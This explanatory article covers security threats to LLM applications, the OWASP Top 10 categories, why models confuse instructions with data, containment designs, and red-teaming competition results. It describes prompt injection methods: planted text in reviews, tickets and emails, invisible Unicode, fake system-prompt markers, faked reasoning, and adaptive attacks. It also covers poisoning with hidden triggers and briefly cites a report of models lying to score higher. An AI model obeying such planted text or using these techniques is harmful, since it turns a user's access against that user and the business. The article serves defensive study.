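# Security threats to large language model applications and how security leaders rank them

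## What an LLM application is and where it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Companies usually build the model into software that gives it standing instructions, documents, connections to other systems and a user interface. This whole piece of software is an LLM application. Examples include the chat assistant on a shop's website, a tool that searches a law firm's files, and a program that writes code alongside a developer.

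The security of an LLM application depends on much more than the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model can write to a database. In a company, the chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for weighing these dangers. Much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, first published in 2023, ranks ten kinds of risk. The current edition (OWASP, 2026) draws on expert votes and incident records and is meant for developers, architects, security teams and CISOs.

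### One customer's question, step by step

An imaginary online shop sells kitchen appliances and has a support assistant on its website. A customer tells the assistant that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Before the model responds, the application gathers its input. It starts with the system prompt, the shop's standing instructions ("help customers of this shop; allow refunds within 30 days"). It adds the customer's message, a description of each tool the assistant can use, and the assistant's memory, which is notes from earlier chats with the same customer. Then it searches the shop's help pages, product reviews and old support tickets for passages that resemble the question, and adds the closest matches. This search is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). All of this goes into the context window, the full input the model reads to produce a response.

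The model only produces text. Its first output may be a request, in a fixed format, to look up the customer's order. The surrounding software runs the lookup, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The next output may request a refund of £35, which the software then pays. This can repeat several times before the model writes the reply that the customer sees. An application that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps is called an agent. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from first message to displayed answer into eight stages, with possible loops between the model, its document stores and its tools.

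HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for professional security testers, recommends starting with an inventory of everything that enters the context window, then marking whatever an outsider can write to. Here is that inventory for the shop, with the model and the displayed reply added.

| Part | Who can write to it | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | A customer extracts it and learns the refund rules |
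| Customer's message | Anyone with a browser | The message contains orders that conflict with the shop's |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, and anyone who posts a review or opens a ticket | A review contains planted instructions; a ticket exposes another customer's details |
| Memory | The application, using what customers typed | A planted note carries over into later chats |
| Model | Its maker, and the suppliers of its files and training data | The model has a hidden flaw or a hidden trigger |
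| Tool calls and results | The model, and outside services such as a courier's tracking page | The refund tool pays the wrong person; a tracking result contains instructions |
| Displayed reply | The model | The reply gives wrong advice or leaks private data |

An outsider's text often enters an LLM application far from where it does damage. For example, a malicious review stored among a shop's documents can lead the model to send money through the refund tool. This can happen because the review and the shop's own rules enter the context window as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information.

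### Who attacks, and who suffers

The shop's assistant serves customers, so any stranger can talk to it. The most likely attacker poses as a customer and wants an undeserved refund, somebody else's address or free use of an expensive model. Another attacker might never open the chat, and instead post a review for the retrieval step to pick up. The shop pays for undeserved refunds and the extra computing, while its customers suffer if their data leaks. If the shop bought the assistant from a supplier that serves many retailers, one flaw at the supplier can expose all of those retailers.

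If the same software sits behind a staff login and answers employees' questions from the company's files and mailboxes, strangers can no longer chat with it, but they can still send email. When an employee asks for a summary of the inbox, a stranger's text reaches the model while the assistant is working with that employee's access rights. The attacker in effect uses those rights against the employee and the company. Colleagues also become possible attackers, including administrators, whom Natanzi and Tang list because they have access to logs, prompts and settings. According to HackerDNA, though, most real leaks happen when someone connects a retrieval system to an over-shared drive and the system works as designed.

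Employees' use of public AI tools is different because the company did not build the application. For example, a support worker might paste a complaint containing a customer's name and address into a public chatbot to get help with the reply. The worker means well and no attacker is involved, but the company has lost control of the data. The customer is the most exposed and does not know it has been shared. Security staff call this shadow AI when the organisation has not approved the tool or cannot see its use. An attacker may still get involved later, for instance by breaking into the worker's chatbot account or planting text on a web page that the chatbot summarises. The company would struggle to notice because the software and its logs belong to another company.

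### Vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and risk

If the shop's refund tool accepts any amount, it has a vulnerability, which Natanzi and Tang define as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or an accident can trigger. The threat is the harmful event it makes possible, in this case a fraudulent payout. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause that event. Risk combines likelihood, exposure and impact, which here mean how probable the payout is, how open the tool is to strangers, and how much money the shop could lose.

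An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access has actually occurred. If a researcher shows on a test copy that the tool would pay out £10,000, they have found a vulnerability, but the shop has not had an incident. An incident also doesn't require an attack, since the assistant can refund the wrong customer through an ordinary mistake. Evidence about LLM security often mixes vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents, and a count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many companies have lost money.

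Prompt injection, the attack most specific to LLM applications, uses input that makes a model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input. For example, a customer of the shop might write that the refund policy has been suspended and that the assistant must now approve a £500 refund.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the model will read for someone else. Zhang and colleagues describe a case similar to the shop's, in which a user asks an agent only to summarise a page of product reviews. The page contains hidden text claiming that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and instructing the agent to use the payment tool. Emails, PDFs, code repositories and the results of tool calls can all carry such text. The text can be invisible to people, because some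 Unicode characters do not show on a screen but still reach the model.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its maker's rules, as opposed to the shop's rules on refunds. For example, someone might ask the shop's assistant to play a chemist in a novel, and so obtain instructions for a poison that the model would normally refuse to give. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as different techniques that people often confuse, while Natanzi and Tang accept that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, or the goal of one. They put more weight on whether an attack only draws out forbidden text or changes what the application does. A jailbreak embarrasses the shop if the assistant has no tools, but if it has them, the same trick can end in a command to send, write or delete something.

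Prompt injection is not always malicious. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using an LLM.

### The ten categories on the OWASP list

OWASP arranges its ten categories as a target with three rings, according to DCOD, a French-language cybersecurity site. The outer ring holds the entry points for an attack. The middle ring holds amplifiers, which are weaknesses that carry an attack further or make it worse, and the centre holds the final harms. Attacks travel inwards, and the defender tries to stop them at each ring, working from the centre out. The number after each category below is its 2026 rank.

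#### Entry points

Prompt injection (1) is any input, including images and sound, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. For example, a customer could attach a photograph of the cracked kettle with instructions in faint lettering along one edge.

Supply chain (4) covers what the shop takes from others: the model, its training data, software packages, plug-ins, and adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust a model to a task. The shop's developers might install a free connector for sending email and discover months later that it copies every message to a stranger. HackerDNA also describes "slopsquatting", in which coding assistants generate plausible names for packages that do not exist and attackers register them. A developer who follows the assistant's suggestion then installs the attackers' code.

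Data and model poisoning (5) corrupts data or the model itself, so that harmful behaviour becomes part of the system. For example, a fraudster opens hundreds of fake support tickets that all give the same false phone number for the shop's repair line. If the shop later trains the assistant on its tickets, the assistant starts giving customers that number. The harmful behaviour may also not appear until a particular phrase triggers it, in which case routine tests miss it. Repair is slow because the shop has to recheck the data and then retrain or replace the model.

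#### Amplifiers

Excessive agency (3) means that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a security-testing firm, explains the division with an email summariser that can also send. The shop's assistant divides in the same way:

- its order-lookup tool can also change delivery addresses, which is a function nobody needed;
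- the tool connects to the database through an account that can edit every customer's orders, when one customer's would do;
- it pays a £500 refund without any employee confirming the payment.

Hidden context exposure (8) occurs when a user obtains material from the context window that the developer meant to keep hidden, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions or internal policies. For example, a customer could coax the assistant into listing its tools, learn that refunds under £50 need no approval, and then request a refund of £49. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP rates such exposure anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the material, and tells developers to assume that users can discover all of it.

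Vector and embedding weaknesses (9) arise in retrieval. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then fetch the passages nearest to the question. If the shop's supplier keeps the documents of many retailers in one index, the search may run across the whole index before the application checks who is allowed to see what. The number of results and the response time can then reveal something about a rival's documents, even though the application returns none of them. An attacker who steals the embeddings may also be able to reconstruct the original text from the numbers, and neither method needs a planted instruction.

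Improper output handling (10) is the failure to check a model's output before another program uses it. If the assistant's reply contains code and the support team's browser runs it, the attacker gains initial access to a staff computer. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes a version that works without the victim clicking anything. The reply includes an image link whose address contains private data. The customer's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

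#### Final harms

Sensitive information disclosure (2) is the release of confidential, personal or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The assistant might give one customer another's home address, for example. Besides visible answers, Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the list, names logs, the details that a model passes to its tools, and the timing of responses as possible channels. An outside contractor might, for instance, read a card number in a log file.

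Unbounded consumption (6) means that use of the model isn't adequately limited. An attacker can then block the service, run up the bill or copy the model by collecting its answers in bulk. For example, someone could run a script overnight that sends the assistant long messages with photographs, and each message could set off dozens of further model calls. The script costs almost nothing to run, but the shop pays for the computing. A cap on the number of messages helps only a little, because one message can cost far more than another.

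Misinformation (7) is output that is wrong or unsupported but credible enough for a person or a program to act on. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that the kettle has a five-year guarantee when the guarantee lasts two years, or it might report a returned parcel as received, and the accounts software, which relies on the report, would release the money. Misinformation can look similar to improper output handling, but Respan classes a fault as misinformation when the output is wrong and as improper output handling when the output is used unsafely, whether or not it is right.

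The rings make the list easier to remember, but they do not fit every case. A refund paid to a thief is a harm, but it has no place at the centre of the target and has to count as excessive agency, one ring out. A password in the system prompt is both hidden context and sensitive information. Misinformation can also start a chain of events, as the parcel example shows. Natanzi and Tang avoid treating attack names as exclusive categories because real attacks combine them. In their example, a poisoned document carries an indirect prompt injection disguised with unusual Unicode characters, the model leaks its hidden prompt, and the attacker completes the attack through a tool with too many privileges.

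### Where the agent list takes over

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems that plan, act and make decisions across complex workflows. In the 2026 LLM list, the model is a component inside an application. According to the project leads' statement in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the risk belongs on the agent list once the model becomes an actor, "with tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions".

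OWASP does not apply that sentence literally. If it did, the LLM list would not cover the shop's assistant, which has both tools and memory. Excessive agency, which ranks third on the LLM list, makes little sense for a model without tools. Invicti notes that the entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption both refer to the agent list, and OWASP advises people to read the two lists together.

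The difference is clearer if the shop adds abilities one at a time. An assistant that only answers questions from the help pages falls under the LLM list. Once it has a refund tool, any excess power in that tool still counts as excessive agency, but the agent list covers in more detail how an attacker exploits it. OWASP highlighted tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges when it announced the agent list.

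If the assistant has memory, another agent category applies, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* calls "Memory & Context Poisoning". For example, a customer could persuade the assistant to save a note that their account has standing approval for refunds, and a new chat a week later would start from that note. If the assistant then passes the refund to a warehouse agent that acts on the message without checking who sent it, the weakness is insecure communication between agents, which has no category of its own in the LLM list.

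## Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of SQL, the language for querying databases, into a web form and the database runs it. Developers have a dependable fix for SQL injection, but in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against expecting one for prompt injection, as many developers do. The warning appeared in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research.

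### A query with a slot for data

Suppose the kitchen shop's website lets customers look up an order by email address. A careless developer builds the query by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE email = '[typed text]'
```

A customer who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every order. The fix is a parameterised query:

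```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE email = ?
```

The website now sends the query and the typed text separately. The database works out the structure of the query before the question mark is filled in, then treats whatever fills it as a value to compare with the email column. If an attacker tries the same trick, the database only searches for a customer whose address is `' OR '1'='1`, and finds nobody. Cleverer wording or more attempts would not help the attacker.

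Here is the same request put to a language model:

```
Report the status of this customer's order. Never discuss other orders.
The customer wrote: [typed text]
```

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p||d), where the application joins the developer's prompt p and the outside data d into one string for the model F to process. The model processes the string as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. David C's central premise is that this process has no separate category for instructions. If the customer writes that the shop has lifted its rule about other orders, that sentence enters the same calculation as the rule.

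Developers do tag text in the context window as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge where a passage comes from mainly by how it sounds. If a web page contains a sentence worded like a user's request, the model tends to treat it as one, whatever its tag. The model uses the tag as only one clue to the source, whereas a database always treats an SQL parameter as data.

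David C concludes that there is a strong possibility that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, though he does not offer a proof.

### The confused deputy

He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Suppose a support manager at the shop has an internal assistant that can search all orders and send email from the manager's account.

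1. A stranger opens a ticket about a late toaster. Under the complaint, the ticket tells the support assistant to trace the parcel by emailing the last 50 customers' names and addresses to a "courier".
2. The manager asks the assistant to summarise the day's tickets, and the application adds them to the context window.
3. The model's output includes a request to search the orders. The order system checks the manager's account, which has permission, and returns the records.
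4. The next output asks to send an email. The mail system also checks the manager's account, and sends it.

Both checks worked as designed, because the manager is allowed to read orders and send email. But the stranger, who had neither permission, still benefited from the manager's access.

In ordinary software, a developer can fix this by attaching the original requester's identity to each request, so that the order system checks the stranger's rights. This is difficult in an LLM application because the model computes the tool call from the whole context window, and the surrounding software cannot tell which sentence caused it. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit an LLM.

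### What training can and cannot change

A model can learn a distinction that its architecture does not enforce. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini by rewarding it for following the highest-priority instruction when instructions conflict. The model became more robust, even against attacks that were not in its training, such as fake system messages.

Newer models are also harder to attack. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. In another test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on the older Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

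These results weaken the claim that models obey whatever they read, but they don't guarantee safety. An attacker can send a thousand emails at very little cost. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time in fifteen attempts and about 86% of the time in a thousand. The measured 2.0% is lower than the predicted 3%, which suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attempts, so the 86% figure is only an illustration.

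If the 6,000 failed attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, they would put the success rate below about 1 in 2,000. But a serious attacker can study what failed and try something else, so that estimate may not hold. Willison still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Proofs of impossibility and their assumptions

Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter on the post objected that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might avoid the problem. Several formal results from 2025 and 2026 help determine how broadly the claim applies.

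The most relevant comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. It applies to models that meet three conditions:

- trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations;
- no tamper-proof mechanism keeps the two apart;
- decisions such as whether to call a tool come out of that shared processing.

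The researchers require such decisions to depend on the meaning of untrusted text, not its encoding. A refund request should get the same decision whether it is written in plain English, encoded in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), or followed by a string of meaningless characters.

The proof begins with the lowest possible error rate for telling where a piece of text came from, when trusted and untrusted text are equally common:

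P = ½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical patterns inside the model and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible test for telling the two apart is wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text also affects the model's decisions, because the model could not respond to it otherwise. Training covers only a finite number of the unlimited possible phrasings, so good behaviour on those cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

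This means that such a model cannot provide a guarantee on its own. It does not show that every model will obey some phrasing of an attack, and the two small models that Pant and colleagues tested refused all five of their attacks. For the deeper layers, the overlap is an assumption supported by measurements on one small model. Having the property would also not protect a model from prompt injection, since an assistant that obeyed every planted order, however worded, would have it.

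The reader's point about architecture holds, because the theorem exempts designs that enforce separation. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial example. The method rotates the list of numbers that represents each data token, so "refund" in a ticket enters the model differently from "refund" in the system prompt. This improved benchmark results for separation and resistance to injection without dedicated safety training, but it guarantees neither, and the application still has to label the data correctly.

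Other proofs concern defences placed around a model. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a wrapper D that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Each prompt x has a risk score f(x) and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, so D(x) = x for all of them. A series of safe prompts can approach a prompt that scores exactly τ and so does not count as safe. If similar prompts always get similar rewrites, the wrapper must leave that prompt unchanged too.

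A prompt exactly on the threshold may do no harm in practice. Bhatt and colleagues' proof that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe also requires the risk to rise steeply beyond the threshold. Their theorem does not cover filters that reject prompts outright, checks on outputs, human review or changes to the model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that reject prompts. Under a cryptographic assumption, it constructs models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve but the filter does not. Because the models are specially constructed and the proof concerns requests for harmful output, the result is only indirect evidence about prompt injection in commercial products.

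Separating instructions from data may not be enough to stop these attacks. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That statement is not an instruction, but an assistant that accepts such claims will pay fraudsters, and one that rejects them all will block genuine refunds. Their impossibility argument is informal and assumes that the assistant cannot verify the claim. A company can often avoid this problem by having the software check an approval record that outsiders cannot edit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call, such as a payment's recipient, even when the model follows no outside instruction.

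### Containment

If nobody can guarantee that the model will resist manipulation, the surrounding software has to limit what a manipulated model can do, an approach called containment. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program rules that give the same result every time, whatever the model produces. He tells designers to assume that an attacker could get direct access to every tool the model can call.

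The shop can start with the three causes of excessive agency. Removing unneeded functions is the easiest step. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a search tool returns an email containing a message that the search failed and a request that the agent delete a project folder. An agent without a delete function cannot carry out that request. The shop can also limit the assistant's permissions to reading only the order a ticket is about, and reduce its autonomy by having a person approve consequential actions.

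Restricting where output can go protects data even after the model has read it. The mail tool could send only to the address already on the customer's account, and the chat window could block images from unknown websites.

David C also repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could no longer search orders or use the manager's mailbox after reading the stranger's ticket. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the person who proposed the rule accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

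Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved that a similar rule limits what an agent can leak. Under this rule, the software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could misuse, no later than the first untrusted read. The agent then leaks nothing that a reference version would not also leak, where the reference version runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The proof assumes that a trusted component fixes the plan in advance and that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call. It covers leaks through the content and order of messages, but not leaks through their timing or harmful actions that leak nothing. The drawback of the rule is that an agent that has read an outside email can no longer send a reply.

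Approval avoids that drawback, but its safety depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the software takes this as permission for the next email, whatever it contains. Planted text can then trigger an email containing private data, which uses up the permission, so the software blocks the real reply. Approving the exact recipient and wording is much safer, because the software rejects any other message. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

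### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The shop's ticket assistant has all three. Willison notes that when researchers report such flaws, vendors usually fix them by blocking the way data gets out. But a user who connects several tools can recreate the combination without any vendor noticing. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because web security would count that rate as a failure.

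The trifecta does not cover an undeserved refund, because no data leaves the shop. Under Meta's broader *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. The shop could apply the rule to its ticket assistant in three ways.

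| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What the shop gives up | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only tickets that staff have checked | Automatic handling of new tickets | Little, unless staff miss something |
| Sensitive access | It sees one ticket and no orders, mailbox or customer records | Answers about a particular order | Send false replies in the shop's name |
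| Changes and external communication | It drafts, and a person approves each action | Speed and staff time | Distort a summary or mislead the approver |

Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule does not replace narrow permissions. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then switching off communication before it opens internal systems. Dongol's work shows that if the agent already holds private data when it reads a hostile page, planted text can make it send that data out before the switch.

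### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google and the university ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one to plan and one to read untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the outside content, and writes a short program. For the support manager's request, the program might look like this:

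```
tickets = get_tickets("today")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
post_message("support-team", summary)
```

The second model reads the tickets but has no tools. The stranger's instruction to email customer addresses can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a line to the program. If the program contains alternative steps, outside text may influence which one runs, but it can't create a new one.

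Planted text could still change a value the program uses, such as an address copied from a ticket. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and can check the value against a policy before a tool runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the system as a whole. If the sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still cause the program to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

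CaMeL makes agents less useful, partly because the planner must write code to handle tool results before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks, each carried out by several cooperating agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so a stricter setup might lower the success rate further.

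CaMeL's results with older models look worse, though they come from researchers promoting rival defences. With GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack in the test but more than halved the agent's usefulness when there was no attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens, which raises the cost.

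CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL-protected agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent put a summary of the database into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated those instructions as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this flaw by passing data between agents through a separate channel, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

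*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences. Most were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful, but some designs that constrain an agent's actions withstood attacks adapted to them. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the content the agent read. CaMeL also has trouble with such requests. If the support manager says "do whatever this ticket asks", the planner cannot choose the right steps without reading the stranger's text.

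## Testing models against prompt injection

Containment limits what a manipulated model can do, but a company choosing a model also wants to know how often attackers manage to manipulate it. Several groups now measure this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

In a typical test of indirect injection, the testers write a scenario with an innocent task and a harmful goal. For the kitchen shop, the task could be to summarise the day's tickets, and the goal could be a £500 refund to a stranger. An attacker writes the text of one ticket, the agent does the task with simulated tools, and a program checks whether the agent requested that refund. The testers repeat this many times to calculate an attack success rate.

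Testers commonly report attackers' success rate as either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If attackers make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeed three times, always in the same scenario, the first rate is 3% and the second is 10%. Testers often use the same name for both.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents running on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios without knowing which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the UK and US government AI institutes handled appeals.

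More than 62,000 attempts in the challenge succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of harmful behaviour tested. Indirect attacks worked far better than direct ones.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Make the agent adopt a harmful objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
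| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were more successful than direct attacks on every goal that has figures for both, so the mix of goals does not explain the difference. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, which matter most for an agent with a refund tool.

The overall success rate, for direct and indirect attacks together, was 12.7% per user session. The rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), because one session can contain many attempts.

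Many of the winning attacks imitated a trusted source. Some participants wrapped new rules in the markers that normally enclose a system prompt. Others faked model reasoning that found the request acceptable, or pretended that a new session had started under different rules. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where text comes from largely by how it sounds. Some attacks needed almost no adjustment for a new target. One template with a slot for the harmful request worked on 58% of the behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

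Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the challenge. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% when tested with ten. Every attack had already worked at least once, so the figures apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven methods. More capable models were not consistently safer, and extra reasoning time made little difference.

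### Attacks adapted to a defence

Many companies add a defence to the model they buy, and the developers of these defences usually publish a low attack success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most developers had reported rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of older attacks or against generic attack programs with little computing power. A real attacker can find out which defence a company uses and design an attack for it.

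The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same. Their search method runs candidate attacks against the defended model and scores the results. A language model then rewrites the promising candidates, and the cycle repeats. They also used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model trains on its own successes, and methods that calculate which changes to the text would help the attack most. In addition, they ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The researchers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

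Prompt Sandwiching, one of the simpler defences, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. On a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack told the agent that it had to complete an access check before it could carry out the user's request, and the steps of the "check" carried out the attacker's goal. Repeating the request does not help against this attack, because the check appears to be part of fulfilling the request.

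Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. They tested whether a defence could be broken but did not measure the resources needed. They also used different tests for different defences, so their results cannot be used to rank the 12 defences. The results do show that a defence's score against old attacks is poor evidence of how it will perform against new ones.

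### Attacks that the user does not notice

In the 2025 challenge, an attack could succeed even if the agent's reply revealed it. A second public competition, with results published in March 2026, also required attacks to go unnoticed by the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

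In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it.

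Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of several companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper, but participants saw the models only under random names.

These lower figures don't establish that models had become several times safer since 2025, because the models and scenarios were different, the attacks had to stay hidden, and the researchers calculated success rates per attempt instead of per session. The attackers did have some advantages, however. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger, down to details such as the identifier of an email. An outsider attacking the shop would have to discover or guess these things. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how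 vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that each model had more than a few weaknesses. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. However, the researchers also published 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that did not work on any closed model. In the 2025 challenge, too, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones. A company that picks a weak model is therefore exposed to attacks developed for other companies' products.

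### Results for current models

Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. Attackers allowed up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end of the range, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

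Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own computers. iAfrica reports that such models were generally easier to manipulate. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a company hosting a model itself depends on the model's built-in resistance. He also warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

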